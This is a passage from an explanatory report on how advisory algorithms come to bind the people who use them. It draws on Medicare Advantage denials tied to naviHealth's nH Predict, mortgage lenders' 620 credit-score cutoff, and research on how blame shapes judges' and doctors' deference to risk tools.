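*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests for admission to nursing facilities in June 2024. It found that naviHealth handled half of the requests and refused 14% of those, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed.

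Across all 19 insurers in the study, patients or their doctors appealed 18% of refusals and won 95% of those appeals. Of every 100 refusals, about 17 were reversed, one was upheld, and 82 were never appealed. The high success rate suggests that something was wrong with the first decisions, but it does not give the share of all refusals that were mistaken, because most were never appealed.

We can also learn little about nH Predict from these figures, because they concern admissions in 2024 and UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the tool for admissions in 2023. If that is true, naviHealth's staff were not using the tool when they made the many refusals that were later overturned on appeal.

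The often-repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" has a similar weakness. Potter traces it to a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, in which patients' families allege that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 1,000 denials, that would be two appeals and roughly two reversals. People probably appeal more often when their case is strong, although some of the sickest patients are too ill to appeal.

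By December 2022, UnitedHealthcare had a working group on how machine learning could predict which cases patients were most likely to appeal and win, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*. An insurer could use such predictions to avoid bad denials, or to find denials that patients were unlikely to contest.

### What the courts have decided

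Judges have ruled for individual patients. More than a year after Walter's insurer stopped paying, a federal judge called its decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her thousands of dollars. UnitedHealthcare sent Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg, a denial a couple of days after the discharge date the algorithm had predicted. She could not put weight on the leg, and staff were moving her with a hoist. She lost her first two appeals and ran up a bill of almost $40,000 before a judge ordered the insurer to pay in full. The rulings settled what the insurers owed but did not determine what part the software had played.

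The lawsuit *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which patients' families filed in Minnesota in November 2023, could settle the second question. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The families' *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company set the 1% target to limit its employees' discretion, and that it disciplined and fired those who deviated from the projections. A suit against another insurer, *Barrows et al v. Humana Inc* (2024), makes the same allegation about Humana's work with naviHealth.

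In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the Lokken claims because federal Medicare law pre-empted them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the court can ask whether the company kept that promise. The case is therefore about who, or what, made the decisions, not whether nH Predict is accurate or even whether the patients deserved more care.

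No court has yet answered how clinical decision support turns into an instruction. The *Order* of 9 March 2026 from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its makers designed it to supplant physicians' decisions, but not the source code or the underlying data. UnitedHealth had objected that one of the families' questions wrongly assumed the tool makes coverage decisions. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins replied that the parties could argue about that later.

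The dispute has since shifted to whether members overpaid for their insurance. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the families argue that members did, because they did not get the review process they were paying for. UnitedHealth wanted to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which generally bars lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The families objected that this defence came more than a year after the deadline, but on 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed it.

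The court has not yet decided whether the families can sue on behalf of all affected members. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave them until 31 December 2026 to request this and set December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial. In September the judge told both sides to propose new dates, so a trial may come later.

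### Cigna's PxDx and the one-second review

Another insurer, Cigna, faces a lawsuit over PxDx, a system that checks whether a billed procedure matches the patient's diagnosis. According to Potter's summary of the complaint, PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Cigna is fighting the case.

At that speed a doctor would deny 3,600 claims in an hour, while a doctor who spent five minutes on each file would get through 12. If the allegation is right, Cigna's doctors cannot have formed a view of each case and were simply signing denials, so no one had to pressure them into setting their view aside. The naviHealth coordinators whom STAT described, by contrast, knew their patients but felt unable to act on what they knew. A system that runs the way PxDx allegedly did is close to an algorithmic rule, even though a doctor's name on the denial makes it look like an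 advisory tool.

A time log is useful evidence because, unlike the trial judge's statement in the Loomis case, it does not depend on anyone's account of their own reasoning. A doctor who signed hundreds of denials in ten minutes would find it hard to claim that each patient received an individual review.

### Targets, logs and who pays for departing

Recording when staff depart from advice is not enough to make the advice binding. The hospital in Medina recorded doctors' reasons for overriding drug alerts, and doctors still overrode more than nine in ten alerts. A log starts to constrain staff when managers use it to judge them, as with the invented ward's compliance report and naviHealth's reported target. Both measure only whether staff did what the tool advised. Checking whether staff decided well would require finding out what the patients had needed, which is slow and expensive. Comparing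 a discharge date with a predicted date takes almost no effort, which is probably one reason organisations choose such targets.

Departing from an algorithm's advice also has more serious consequences for some people than for others. A doctor who overrides a drug alert loses a few seconds and takes on a small risk of a malpractice claim. According to STAT, a naviHealth coordinator who kept patients in care longer than projected risked her job. If she kept to the projection and it was wrong, the patient had to pay, appeal or go without care. An insurer that loses such an appeal mostly pays what it already owed.

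UnitedHealth's main safeguard, that only physicians can deny care, does not remove this pressure, because coordinators decide which cases to approve and which to send to a physician. If a target makes approval risky for coordinators, they will send more cases to physicians and send them earlier. Some patients whose cases would otherwise never have reached a physician will then lose coverage, even if every physician decides independently.

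The March order in the Lokken case requires UnitedHealth to produce records that could show whether nH Predict's estimates became binding. The records cover performance evaluations, pay and discipline for care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017. UnitedHealthcare began using nH Predict in July 2019, so the records include the time before and after. If coordinators whose patients stayed longer than projected began to get worse evaluations or lose their jobs after that date, the estimate was binding in practice. If nothing changed for them, UnitedHealth's description of the tool as a guide becomes much more believable.

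## How did credit scores become lending cutoffs?

Pressure on American mortgage lenders to follow credit scores came from the companies that buy their loans, whereas at naviHealth the reported pressure to follow the software came from managers. In the 1990s the two largest buyers, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, told lenders to look harder at applicants with scores below 620, but did not tell lenders to refuse them. The 620 line later became a minimum, which Fannie Mae did not drop until November 2025, and then only for loans that go through its own software.

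### What a credit score leaves out

The usual American credit score is the FICO score, named after the Fair Isaac Corporation. It ranks people by how likely they are to have credit trouble in the next two years, from a single missed payment to bankruptcy. Nearly all scores fall between 500 and 800, and a higher score means less risk. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, a study of how mortgage lenders used the score, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) explain that it is based on a person's credit history but not their income or assets, so someone who lost their job last week can still have an excellent score. Mortgage lenders also care about risk well beyond two years, and researchers at Freddie Mac found that the score's predictive power fell by about a quarter over three to five years.

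As with bail, a lender's cutoff depends not only on the prediction but also on what the lender earns from a good loan, what it loses on a bad one and what it costs to find out more. In *Securitization and moral hazard*, Bubb and Kaufman (2014) argue that lenders' cutoffs came from rules about how carefully to check applicants, and they set out a simple model of such a rule. Suppose a lender lends $100 and gets back $110 from borrowers who repay and nothing from those who default. It can investigate an applicant for $1, and these investigations expose one in five future defaulters.

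If 95% of applicants with a given score would repay, investigating 100 of them costs $100 and on average identifies one who would default, which saves $100. Above 95%, the lender should lend without investigating, and below it, investigate first. At 90%, the lender investigates 100 people, turns away two and lends $9,800 to the rest. It gets back $9,900, which just covers the loans and the checks. Below 90%, it should refuse everyone.

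The same score has two cutoffs, one for investigating an applicant and one for refusing the loan. Both depend on the lender's costs. If an investigation cost 50 cents, the lender should investigate everyone below 97.5%. Real lenders can also recover money by selling the house, so the actual percentages would differ.

### A line for looking harder

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, who can then use the money to make new loans. The two companies bundle the mortgages into securities and sell them to investors, which is called securitisation. They also guarantee the payments, so they lose money when lenders choose borrowers badly. Fannie Mae's research in the 1990s found that a very small group of borrowers, those with credit scores of 620 or less, accounted for about half of eventual defaults.

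In 1995 Freddie Mac wrote to lenders and set three levels of review:

- Above 660, a basic review to confirm that the borrower was willing to repay.
- From 620 to 660, a comprehensive review of the borrower's whole credit history.
- Below 620, a "particularly detailed review". The lender should treat the score as a strong sign of insufficient willingness to repay, unless there were extenuating circumstances.

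Fannie Mae soon adopted the same cutoffs. According to a history that Bubb and Kaufman cite, it had little choice, because lenders were sending it the loans that Freddie Mac's new rules had screened out.

Neither Fannie Mae nor Freddie Mac set a minimum score. Fannie Mae's 1997 guidance let an underwriter, the employee who assesses a loan application, approve someone with a score below 620 if other facts made up for it. Lenders seem to have read the guidance more strictly, judging by how often both companies corrected them. In 1998 two writers noted that Fannie Mae "constantly and consistently" told lenders it would buy loans below 620, and that Freddie Mac had repeatedly advised them not to treat the number as an absolute threshold.

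Lenders had agreed by contract to review applications more closely, though the outcome of the review remained advisory. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could audit loans, make lenders buy back those that broke the guidelines, and stop doing business with a lender altogether.

### How the software spread the line

From the mid-1990s, most lenders began to use one of two programs, Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter or Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector. The lender enters the applicant's credit score, debts, income and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. The program then recommends approving the loan or referring it to a human underwriter, but never refusing it.

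The programs calculated risk smoothly, so one point on the credit score should have made almost no difference. But their designers also added fixed rules, some of which applied only to scores below 620. An applicant with a score of 619 was therefore noticeably more likely to be referred than a similar applicant with 620.

When the software approved an applicant, the lender usually made the loan. A referral led to manual underwriting, in which an employee collects more documents, asks about missed payments and may interview the applicant. Lenders therefore used their own judgement mostly on applicants below the cutoff and relied on the software for many of those above it. This means the software's approvals were more likely than its referrals to be binding in practice.

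Lenders also used the programs for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could not buy, such as "jumbo" mortgages above the legal size limit. Private companies that bought and securitised loans often required lenders to use them. Keys and colleagues looked at the lending criteria of several of the 50 largest subprime lenders, which served riskier borrowers, and found that nearly all used a credit score cutoff of 620.

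### The jump at 620

Keys and colleagues compared loans to borrowers scoring just above and just below 620, as Stevenson and Doleac did with Virginia's sentencing score. They used more than a million securitised subprime home loans from 2001 to 2006. The number of Americans with each credit score changes smoothly, so a sudden change at 620 must come from how the market treated borrowers.

The clearest results were for low-documentation loans, for which borrowers gave little or no proof of income. On average, there were about 110% more of these loans just above a score of 620 than just below it. The loans just above 620 also defaulted more often, although their borrowers had slightly better scores. The difference was roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage point, or 10–25% of the average default rate of about 5%.

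Keys and colleagues argue that securitisation led lenders to check borrowers less carefully when their scores were above 620. Investors preferred loans above that score, which made them easier to sell, but saw only recorded facts such as the score and the interest rate. A lender that expected to sell a loan therefore gained little by discovering that the borrower's job was insecure.

Bubb and Kaufman object that a sample of sold loans cannot show whether loans above the line were easier to sell. Suppose a lender makes 100 loans at 619 and sells 90, then makes 200 at 620 and sells 180. The number of sold loans has doubled, but the chance of selling each one is still 90%. They used data that also included loans the lenders had kept:

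| Loans made in 2003–2007 | Rise in default rate at 620 | Change in share of loans sold at 620 |
|---|---|---|
| Within Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's size limit | 3.3 points, from 23.2% | −0.6 points |
| Jumbo | 3.4 points | +2.0 points, from 80.7% |

The number of jumbo loans roughly doubled, from 1,530 at a score of 619 to 3,238 at 620. Lenders were clearly treating borrowers at the two scores differently, but the chance of selling a loan barely changed from 619 to 620. Defaults also jumped at 660, the other cutoff in Freddie Mac's letter. The jump in lending at 620 persisted after the private market for mortgage securities collapsed in 2008, and was largest in 2009–2010. Bubb and Kaufman conclude that lenders were following the guidance itself, directly or through the software.

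The two sides also disagree about Georgia and New Jersey, which passed strict laws against predatory lending in the early 2000s and soon weakened them. Keys and colleagues found that the jump in the number of loans shrank while the strict laws were in force, which they attribute to investors avoiding loans from those states. Bubb and Kaufman reply that the laws also restricted risky lending directly, and that the share of loans sold did not fall in either state.

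In a later paper, *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), Keys, Seru and Vig also used data on loans that banks had kept. They again found that securitisation affected lenders' checks on low-documentation subprime loans, through both the share of loans sold and the time it took to sell them. Bubb and Kaufman had found almost no difference in time to sale. They had also objected to singling out low-documentation loans, because asking for fewer documents is itself a way of checking less.

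Bubb and Kaufman better explain where the cutoff came from, because it appears in the letters and remained after the private investors who were supposed to have caused it were gone. Being able to sell loans easily may still have made some subprime lenders careless. On either account, lenders took the cutoff from the companies that bought loans instead of working one out from their own costs.

Lenders still made many loans to borrowers with scores below 620, so the jump does not show that they treated a lower score as an automatic refusal. The extra checks seem to have been useful, because borrowers just below 620 who passed them defaulted less often than borrowers just above it who had faced fewer checks.

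### A loan that nobody will buy

A bank can lend its depositors' money and keep the loan for 30 years, but many American mortgage lenders have no deposits. They borrow from a short-term credit line, make the loan, sell it and repay the line. A lender with a $10 million line that makes $250,000 loans can have 40 loans waiting for a buyer at once. If a loan officer approves eight loans that nobody will buy at full price, a fifth of the line is tied up, and the lender must keep paying interest on it or sell the loans at a loss.

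A loan officer can approve a borrower with a score of 610, but the buyer can refuse the loan. A lender that depends on selling its loans will soon tell its staff to stop making ones it cannot sell. The buyer's policy therefore makes the score binding on the loan officer, even though the lender alone formally decides. The EU's highest court has examined this division of roles in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA.

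Lenders' practical freedom to approve borrowers with credit scores below 620 depended on who would buy the loans. Before 2008, a lender could still sell such a loan to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac after a careful manual review, so the threshold mostly meant extra time and some risk of having to buy the loan back. Then Fannie Mae introduced a minimum score, with some exceptions, and private buyers almost vanished. Private companies issued $1,146 billion of mortgage securities in 2006 and $58 billion in 2008. This left lenders with few other buyers for loans that Fannie Mae turned down.

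Approving a loan against the software's advice can also leave the lender with more of the risk. Under Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025), if Desktop Underwriter approves a loan and issues a particular message, Fannie Mae will not hold the lender responsible for certain debts that the borrower concealed. A lender that approves the same borrower on its own judgement does not get this protection.

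### The end of the minimum, for the software

The same announcement removed the 620 minimum for new loans submitted to Desktop Underwriter from 16 November 2025, so the program now relies on its own analysis of the borrower's risk. Freddie Mac had already made a similar change, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae Ending Its Hard 620 Score Cutoff*. Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans* reports that Bill Pulte, who heads the agency that regulates both companies, called the change a "small or nothing deal for underwriting". That is plausible, because the program had calculated its own risk rating from the borrower's credit report since 2000, and the minimum was an extra rule.

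Human underwriters, unlike the software, must still apply a minimum score. Fannie Mae's *B3-5.1-01, General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026), updated in November, requires at least 620 for manually underwritten fixed-rate loans and 640 for adjustable-rate ones, with some exceptions, including for borrowers who have no score. Suppose two borrowers each score 610. If the software approves the first, Fannie Mae can buy the loan. If it refers the second to an underwriter, who learns that the borrower missed payments during a hospital stay, Fannie Mae will normally still refuse to buy the loan. In 1997, Fannie Mae let underwriters make that kind of exception.

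Other buyers can also keep minimum scores that Fannie Mae has dropped. Pennymac, which buys mortgages from other lenders, dropped the minimum for standard loans too, but kept a minimum of 620 for one refinancing programme and 680 for Fannie Mae's renovation loans. A lender that sells to Pennymac has to meet Pennymac's rules, whatever the software recommends.

The scores are changing too. In April 2026 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began accepting VantageScore 4.0, a rival to FICO, from selected lenders. They also added FICO 10T, a newer FICO model, to their guides. FHFA's *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (2026) calls these their first new models in decades. *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026) reports that all lenders have been able to use VantageScore since September, and that 37% of that month's conventional applications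 in Desktop Underwriter included one. The first lenders should start delivering FICO 10T loans in December 2027. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, will accept both models from January 2027.

A person's FICO score and VantageScore can differ widely. An executive at the lender United Wholesale Mortgage told reporters that many borrowers have gaps such as a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. Fannie Mae still uses scores to set its price adjustments, so the higher score could save such a borrower thousands of dollars. A loan originator with 23 years' experience said people with long credit histories may instead score lower on VantageScore.

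A cutoff of 620 therefore excludes different people depending on the model, yet Fannie Mae's general requirements list the same minimum for both. Lenders may choose either model if they use it for every borrower on the loan. When a borrower's FICO score of 610 is below the manual minimum, a loan officer may now be able to meet it by ordering a score from the other model.

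## Why is following the recommendation safer for the person who decides?

Someone who makes a mistake by following a tool's recommendation can share the blame with whoever wrote the tool, while someone who makes a mistake by rejecting it has to explain that alone. Fannie Mae's rules formalize this difference by protecting lenders from some losses only if its software approved the loan. Judges and doctors have no such rule, but voters, newspapers and juries can likewise blame them less for a mistake if they followed the recommendation.

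### Mistakes that nobody can see

If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, there is a victim, a police report and a release order with the judge's name on it. Jailing a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble leaves no evidence of the mistake. Suppose that 100 defendants each have a 20% chance of offending before trial. If the judge releases them all, about 20 will offend, and anyone can find out who they are. If she jails them all, about 80 people who would not have offended will be in jail, with no way to identify them.

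McKay notes that lenders have the same problem. A bank learns which borrowers default, but not which of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Almost all American state judges regularly have to seek re-election or reappointment, and 29 states elect their trial judges, according to a brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018) for the American Constitution Society, a legal advocacy group. Voters are thought to turn against a judge whose released defendant commits a crime, but they may never notice needless detention. Other research cited in the brief found that judges pass harsher sentences as re-election approaches.

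A judge who worries about her career will lean towards detention even without any software. Software can strengthen or weaken that tendency, depending on what it recommends and who will be blamed if the decision turns out badly.

### The price of being wrong against advice

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models what happens when rejecting advice carries a penalty. In its version of the bail decision, a judge can make two mistakes. Needless caution, with loss c_I, is jailing someone who would have behaved. Harmful risk, with loss c_II, is releasing someone who then offends or misses court. These are the same harms as *F* and *M* in the earlier formula for the bail cutoff.

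McLaughlin and Spiess then add an extra loss, Δ_II. Only the judge bears it, and only if she releases someone against a recommendation to detain and that person goes on to offend.

| | Judge detains | Judge releases |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant would have behaved | c_I | 0 |
| Defendant would offend or miss court | 0 | c_II, plus Δ_II if the tool recommended detention |

Let *p* be the judge's own estimate of the risk, given everything she knows, including the recommendation. Without the extra loss, she should follow the earlier formula and release the person when *p* is below c_I / (c_I + c_II). With the extra loss, the expected loss from a release against advice rises from *p* × c_II to *p* × (c_II + Δ_II), and the cutoff falls to c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II).

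Suppose c_I is 1, c_II is 4 and Δ_II is 15. The ordinary cutoff is then 1/5, or 20%. When the tool recommends detention, the cutoff falls to 1/20, or 5%.

If the judge puts a defendant's risk at 10%, releasing him has an expected loss of 0.4 for society and detaining him has one of 0.9, so he should be released. But the judge's own expected loss from releasing him is 0.1 × 19 = 1.9, so she detains him. Her 10% estimate already takes the recommendation into account, so she is jailing someone she believes should be free. The advice is binding in practice for defendants between 5% and 20%. She would detain those above 20% anyway, and she still releases those below 5%. A larger penalty widens this range. If Δ_II were 95, she would release people against advice only below 1%.

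A judge can also face an extra loss, Δ_I, for needlessly detaining someone the algorithm recommended releasing. In principle it works the same way and raises the cutoff. If Δ_I were 3, the judge would release everyone with a risk below 50%. But people can punish only the mistakes they notice, and nobody can tell whether a detained defendant would have behaved. This penalty can therefore hardly arise in bail decisions unless a court or agency counts every departure from the recommendation, right or wrong.

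McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why Δ_II might exist. One is institutional, such as an audit or a public backlash. The other is psychological. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, measured from some reference point, and the recommended action may become that reference point. Even a judge who faces no outside scrutiny could then feel worse about a mistake she made against advice than about the same mistake made without any. The formula is the same in both cases, but an organisation can remove an audit much more easily than it can stop people from feeling regret.

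The extra loss does harm because it makes the judge stop using what she knows and the algorithm does not. How much harm depends on the case. McLaughlin and Spiess use a toy example in which the judge and the algorithm each see a different number between 0 and 1, and the defendant will offend if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends detention when its number is above one half. With the losses used above, the results are as follows:

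| | Average loss to society per defendant | Share released when the tool recommends detention |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without a tool | 0.40 | – |
| Judge with the tool, no penalty | 0.20 | 10% |
| Judge with the tool, Δ_II = 15 | 0.21 | 2.5% |

The penalty makes the judge release only a quarter as many people against the tool's advice, but in this example the tool keeps almost all of its benefit, because the algorithm's number is as informative as the judge's and she still uses her own judgement when the tool recommends release. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in other settings any recommendation leads to a worse outcome than none, which is one reason they suggest withholding recommendations in doubtful cases. The distortion tends to be larger when outcomes are hard to predict, because a judge who can't be sure of avoiding a mistake has more reason to avoid the kind that gets her into trouble.

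### Kentucky before and after June 2011

A recommendation can also make a decision safer by reducing the blame for a mistake made in following it. Albright models this possibility with judges who care only about their reputations. If a judge requires money bail and the defendant pays, goes home and offends, she looks prudent and her reputation doesn't suffer, but if she requires no money and the defendant offends, she looks careless.

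Suppose that half of the defendants who are asked for money cannot pay and stay in jail, that each such detention does the judge 1 unit of harm, and that a release that ends up looking careless does her 4. She will ask for money when 4*p* is more than 0.5, where *p* is the defendant's risk, so her cutoff is 12.5%. If a recommendation to release cuts her blame from 4 to 2, the cutoff rises to 25%, and she now releases a defendant with a 20% risk without asking for money.

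Albright tested this in Kentucky, where the court system's pretrial service had built its own risk tool, a checklist of twelve questions. An officer interviewed the defendant, added up the points and phoned a judge within 24 hours of the booking, and the judge decided in a few minutes. The officer could mention the risk label to the judge but did not have to.

The law of June 2011 recommended release without money bail for defendants labeled low or moderate risk. It also required the officer and the judge to discuss the label, but it did not change the scoring.

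A small difference between defendants could decide whether there was a recommendation. A defendant with a stable address and income scored 13 if he had a pending case (7 points), a missed court date, a misdemeanour conviction and a history of drug abuse (2 points each). That was a moderate score, and the law recommended releasing him without money bail. One old felony conviction would have raised his score to 14, which was high, and there would have been no recommendation.

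If recommendations only inform judges about risk, the law should not have changed their decisions, because the risk labels were already available. If recommendations protect judges from blame, judges should have become more lenient with low- and moderate-risk defendants but not with high-risk ones. Albright examined about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. She excluded some minor offences to keep the mix of cases the same, because the law had also directed police to issue citations for them instead of making arrests.

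Her first design compares the change over time in the two groups. Before the law, about 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants were released without money bail. Afterwards, this share rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, an increase of about half. The rise appeared at every score from 0 to 13.

In her second design, she compares only defendants near the line between scores of 13 and 14. After the law, those just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those just above it. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, because judges reacted to the word "high" and defendants above the line more often had felony convictions. The remaining 6.2 points are the effect of the recommendation. Among defendants with a score of 14, only 16% were released without money bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

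Both comparisons had a weakness. The law also made it compulsory to discuss the label, so part of the effect might have come from judges hearing it for the first time. To estimate how often this happened, Albright used the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap in lenient decisions at that line was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the labels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, she estimates that the recommendation increased lenient bail by 30–40% for defendants near the cutoff.

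She also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk points, about 7% of cases. No judge needs software to see that they are low risk, yet the share released without money bail rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright sees these results as evidence of reduced liability. She told McKay that because lawmakers wrote the recommendation, they may now share the blame when a lenient decision goes wrong. According to a report Albright cites, judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

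### How long the cover lasted

The effect in Kentucky faded. In a 2018 study of the same law, Megan Stevenson found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of that gain had gone by the beginning of 2016, and quotes Stevenson saying that judges were "going back to their prior ways".

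The effect on jail was smaller still. According to Stevenson and Doleac's brief, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released before trial, with or without bail, rose from 63% to 67%. Many of those who no longer had to pay bail would presumably have paid it and gone home anyway. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the share released would have risen by 37 points. Within a couple of years, the release rate was lower than before the law.

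Some judges released more than 70% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and others almost none. The median judge did so for 37%, rejecting the recommendation about two times in three.

These findings do not contradict Albright's, which extend only to June 2013, when Kentucky stopped using that version of the tool, but they limit how much cover can explain. The law made lenience less risky for judges without making severity riskier. A judge who demanded money against the recommendation needed only a few seconds to say "flight risk", and nobody could later prove her wrong. In McLaughlin and Spiess's terms, Δ_I was close to zero. Judges who went back to their old habits therefore faced no penalty.

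Protection from blame can just as easily encourage harsher decisions. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a defendant released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics complained partly that the bail did not fit the defendant's risk assessment. A school therapist made a similar point about a tool that flags patients as high risk, asking whether, after such a warning, "you're just going to let them go?"

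Lenient advice may also work better where those who appoint judges want lenience. New Jersey's jail population fell sharply after the state introduced a risk tool as part of a larger bail reform. Stevenson and Doleac point out that the state's governor appoints its judges, and that two successive governors had championed reform. The reform changed many things at once, so the comparison with Kentucky is only suggestive.

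### Information or blame?

People may follow a tool because it tells them something they did not know, rather than because they fear blame. The two explanations are indistinguishable in a single case. Suppose the judge again puts a defendant's risk at 10%. If a recommendation to detain convinces her that the risk is really 25%, which is above her ordinary cutoff, she will jail him even if she would face no blame for releasing him. If her estimate stays at 10% but she fears the headlines, she will also jail him, and the court record will be the same.

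Kentucky changed the recommendation while the information stayed the same, which is one way to separate the explanations. The defendants with no risk points provide the most telling evidence, because judges could hardly have learned anything about them from the label.

Still, Albright's evidence rules out one rival explanation but not others. Kentucky's judges may have followed the recommendation because they believed lawmakers were entitled to decide what normal practice should be, not because they feared blame. Or release without money bail may have become the default, which a busy judge accepts unless something seems wrong. Albright says only that her results are consistent with reduced liability, and nobody measured whether the judges felt less exposed to blame.

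Another way is to keep the tool the same and change how much blame the judge can expect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, did this using competitive partisan elections. They studied 38,953 bail hearings between late 2016 and mid-2019 before 55 judges, 17 of whom faced re-election in 2017. These 17 judges and the other 38 had very similar cases. In both groups, for example, 43% of defendants faced a felony charge and the tool recommended detaining 20%.

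These judges did not normally treat the tool as binding. They released 67% of the defendants it recommended detaining, and overrode it in 23% of all cases. But just before an election, the judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain. Shortly after the election, they went back to normal.

The tool had no better information in the weeks before the vote than in the weeks after it, so information cannot explain the change. The consequences of a visible mistake, however, had changed. The judges may also have become stricter with anyone who looked dangerous, in which case they would have detained many of the same people without a tool. It is hard to tell from the study whether a judge was following the recommendation to avoid blame or was merely nervous.

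Pretrial misconduct barely changed, and Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of public scrutiny does not make judges use algorithms more effectively. Their earlier paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), found that judges also become harsher after a violent crime by someone unconnected with the case before them. Most judges' overrides in that study were no better than random, but the best judges, who overreacted less to such events, did better than the algorithm.

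People probably follow advice partly because it gives them information. Virginia's judges faced no formal consequences for ignoring the box that recommended diversion, yet the recommendation changed some of their sentences. But information cannot explain why the same judge follows the same tool more closely in one month than in another.

### Doctors in front of a jury

Judges answer to voters for their mistakes, and doctors may have to answer to a jury. Several research teams have asked members of the public to act as voters or jurors.

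*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, reports an early experiment in which 2,000 American adults each read one of four short stories about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment recommendation. When the system recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar protection. All four stories included an AI system, so the experiment could not show whether doctors would have been better off without one.

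In a study published in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) used scenarios in which a radiologist, a doctor who interprets scans, missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer and the patient was harmed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes five versions. One had no AI. In the others, an AI system had either spotted the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the system made mistakes. The study had 1,334 participants, according to AZmed, a radiology AI company.

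AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had found what the radiologist missed. If both had missed it, the radiologist gained little protection, according to the podcast Code & Cure. Disagreeing with the AI seems to have increased these doctors' liability, while agreeing with it did not reduce their liability much, which is closer to McLaughlin and Spiess's model than to Albright's. One possible reason is that Kentucky's judges could point to a legislature that had told them what to do, whereas a radiologist who agrees with software has still missed the tumour.

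Participants who learned the AI's error rates blamed the radiologist less, which suggests that the penalty is partly a reasonable inference. Dismissing a warning looks careless if the system is rarely wrong, but it is often the right decision if most warnings are false alarms. A jury, however, hears only about the warnings that turned out to be correct, so a radiologist gets no credit for dismissing 50 false alarms and may be sued for dismissing a correct one.

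In 2026 the same team tested whether the order of work affects blame. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a scan, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. In one version, the AI flagged the scan before the radiologist looked at it and called it normal. In the other, the radiologist read the scan twice, once without the AI and once with it. Jurors were less inclined to blame the radiologist who read it twice.

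The AI gave the same correct warning in both versions, and both radiologists rejected it. How much blame a doctor gets for rejecting advice therefore depends partly on whether she can show that she formed her own view. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a second reading also helps when the AI misses the abnormality. Mock jurors also read or hear a short account of a case, while a real jury listens to expert witnesses for days. These experiments are more reliable evidence of what raises or lowers blame than of how many lawsuits a doctor would lose.

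### Feeling responsible

People might also follow a tool because it relieves them of guilt, even if nobody else would blame them. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies, participants saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system had greyed out none, two, four or five of the actions. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash so that everyone would experience a failure.

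Participants who had only one action left, and so no choice to make, felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six actions. Those three groups did not differ in how responsible they felt.

The AI in this experiment removed options, whereas an advisory tool recommends one and leaves the rest available, so a judge can still override it. If she is like the drone supervisors, she will still feel responsible for what happens, and any safety she finds in following the recommendation comes from how others will judge her. The supervisors were volunteers whose crashes hurt nobody, so a judge or a nurse may feel differently. But the result fits the election study, where judges followed the tool more closely when they were about to face voters and stopped doing so once the votes were in.

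## How do workload and override rules discourage disagreement?

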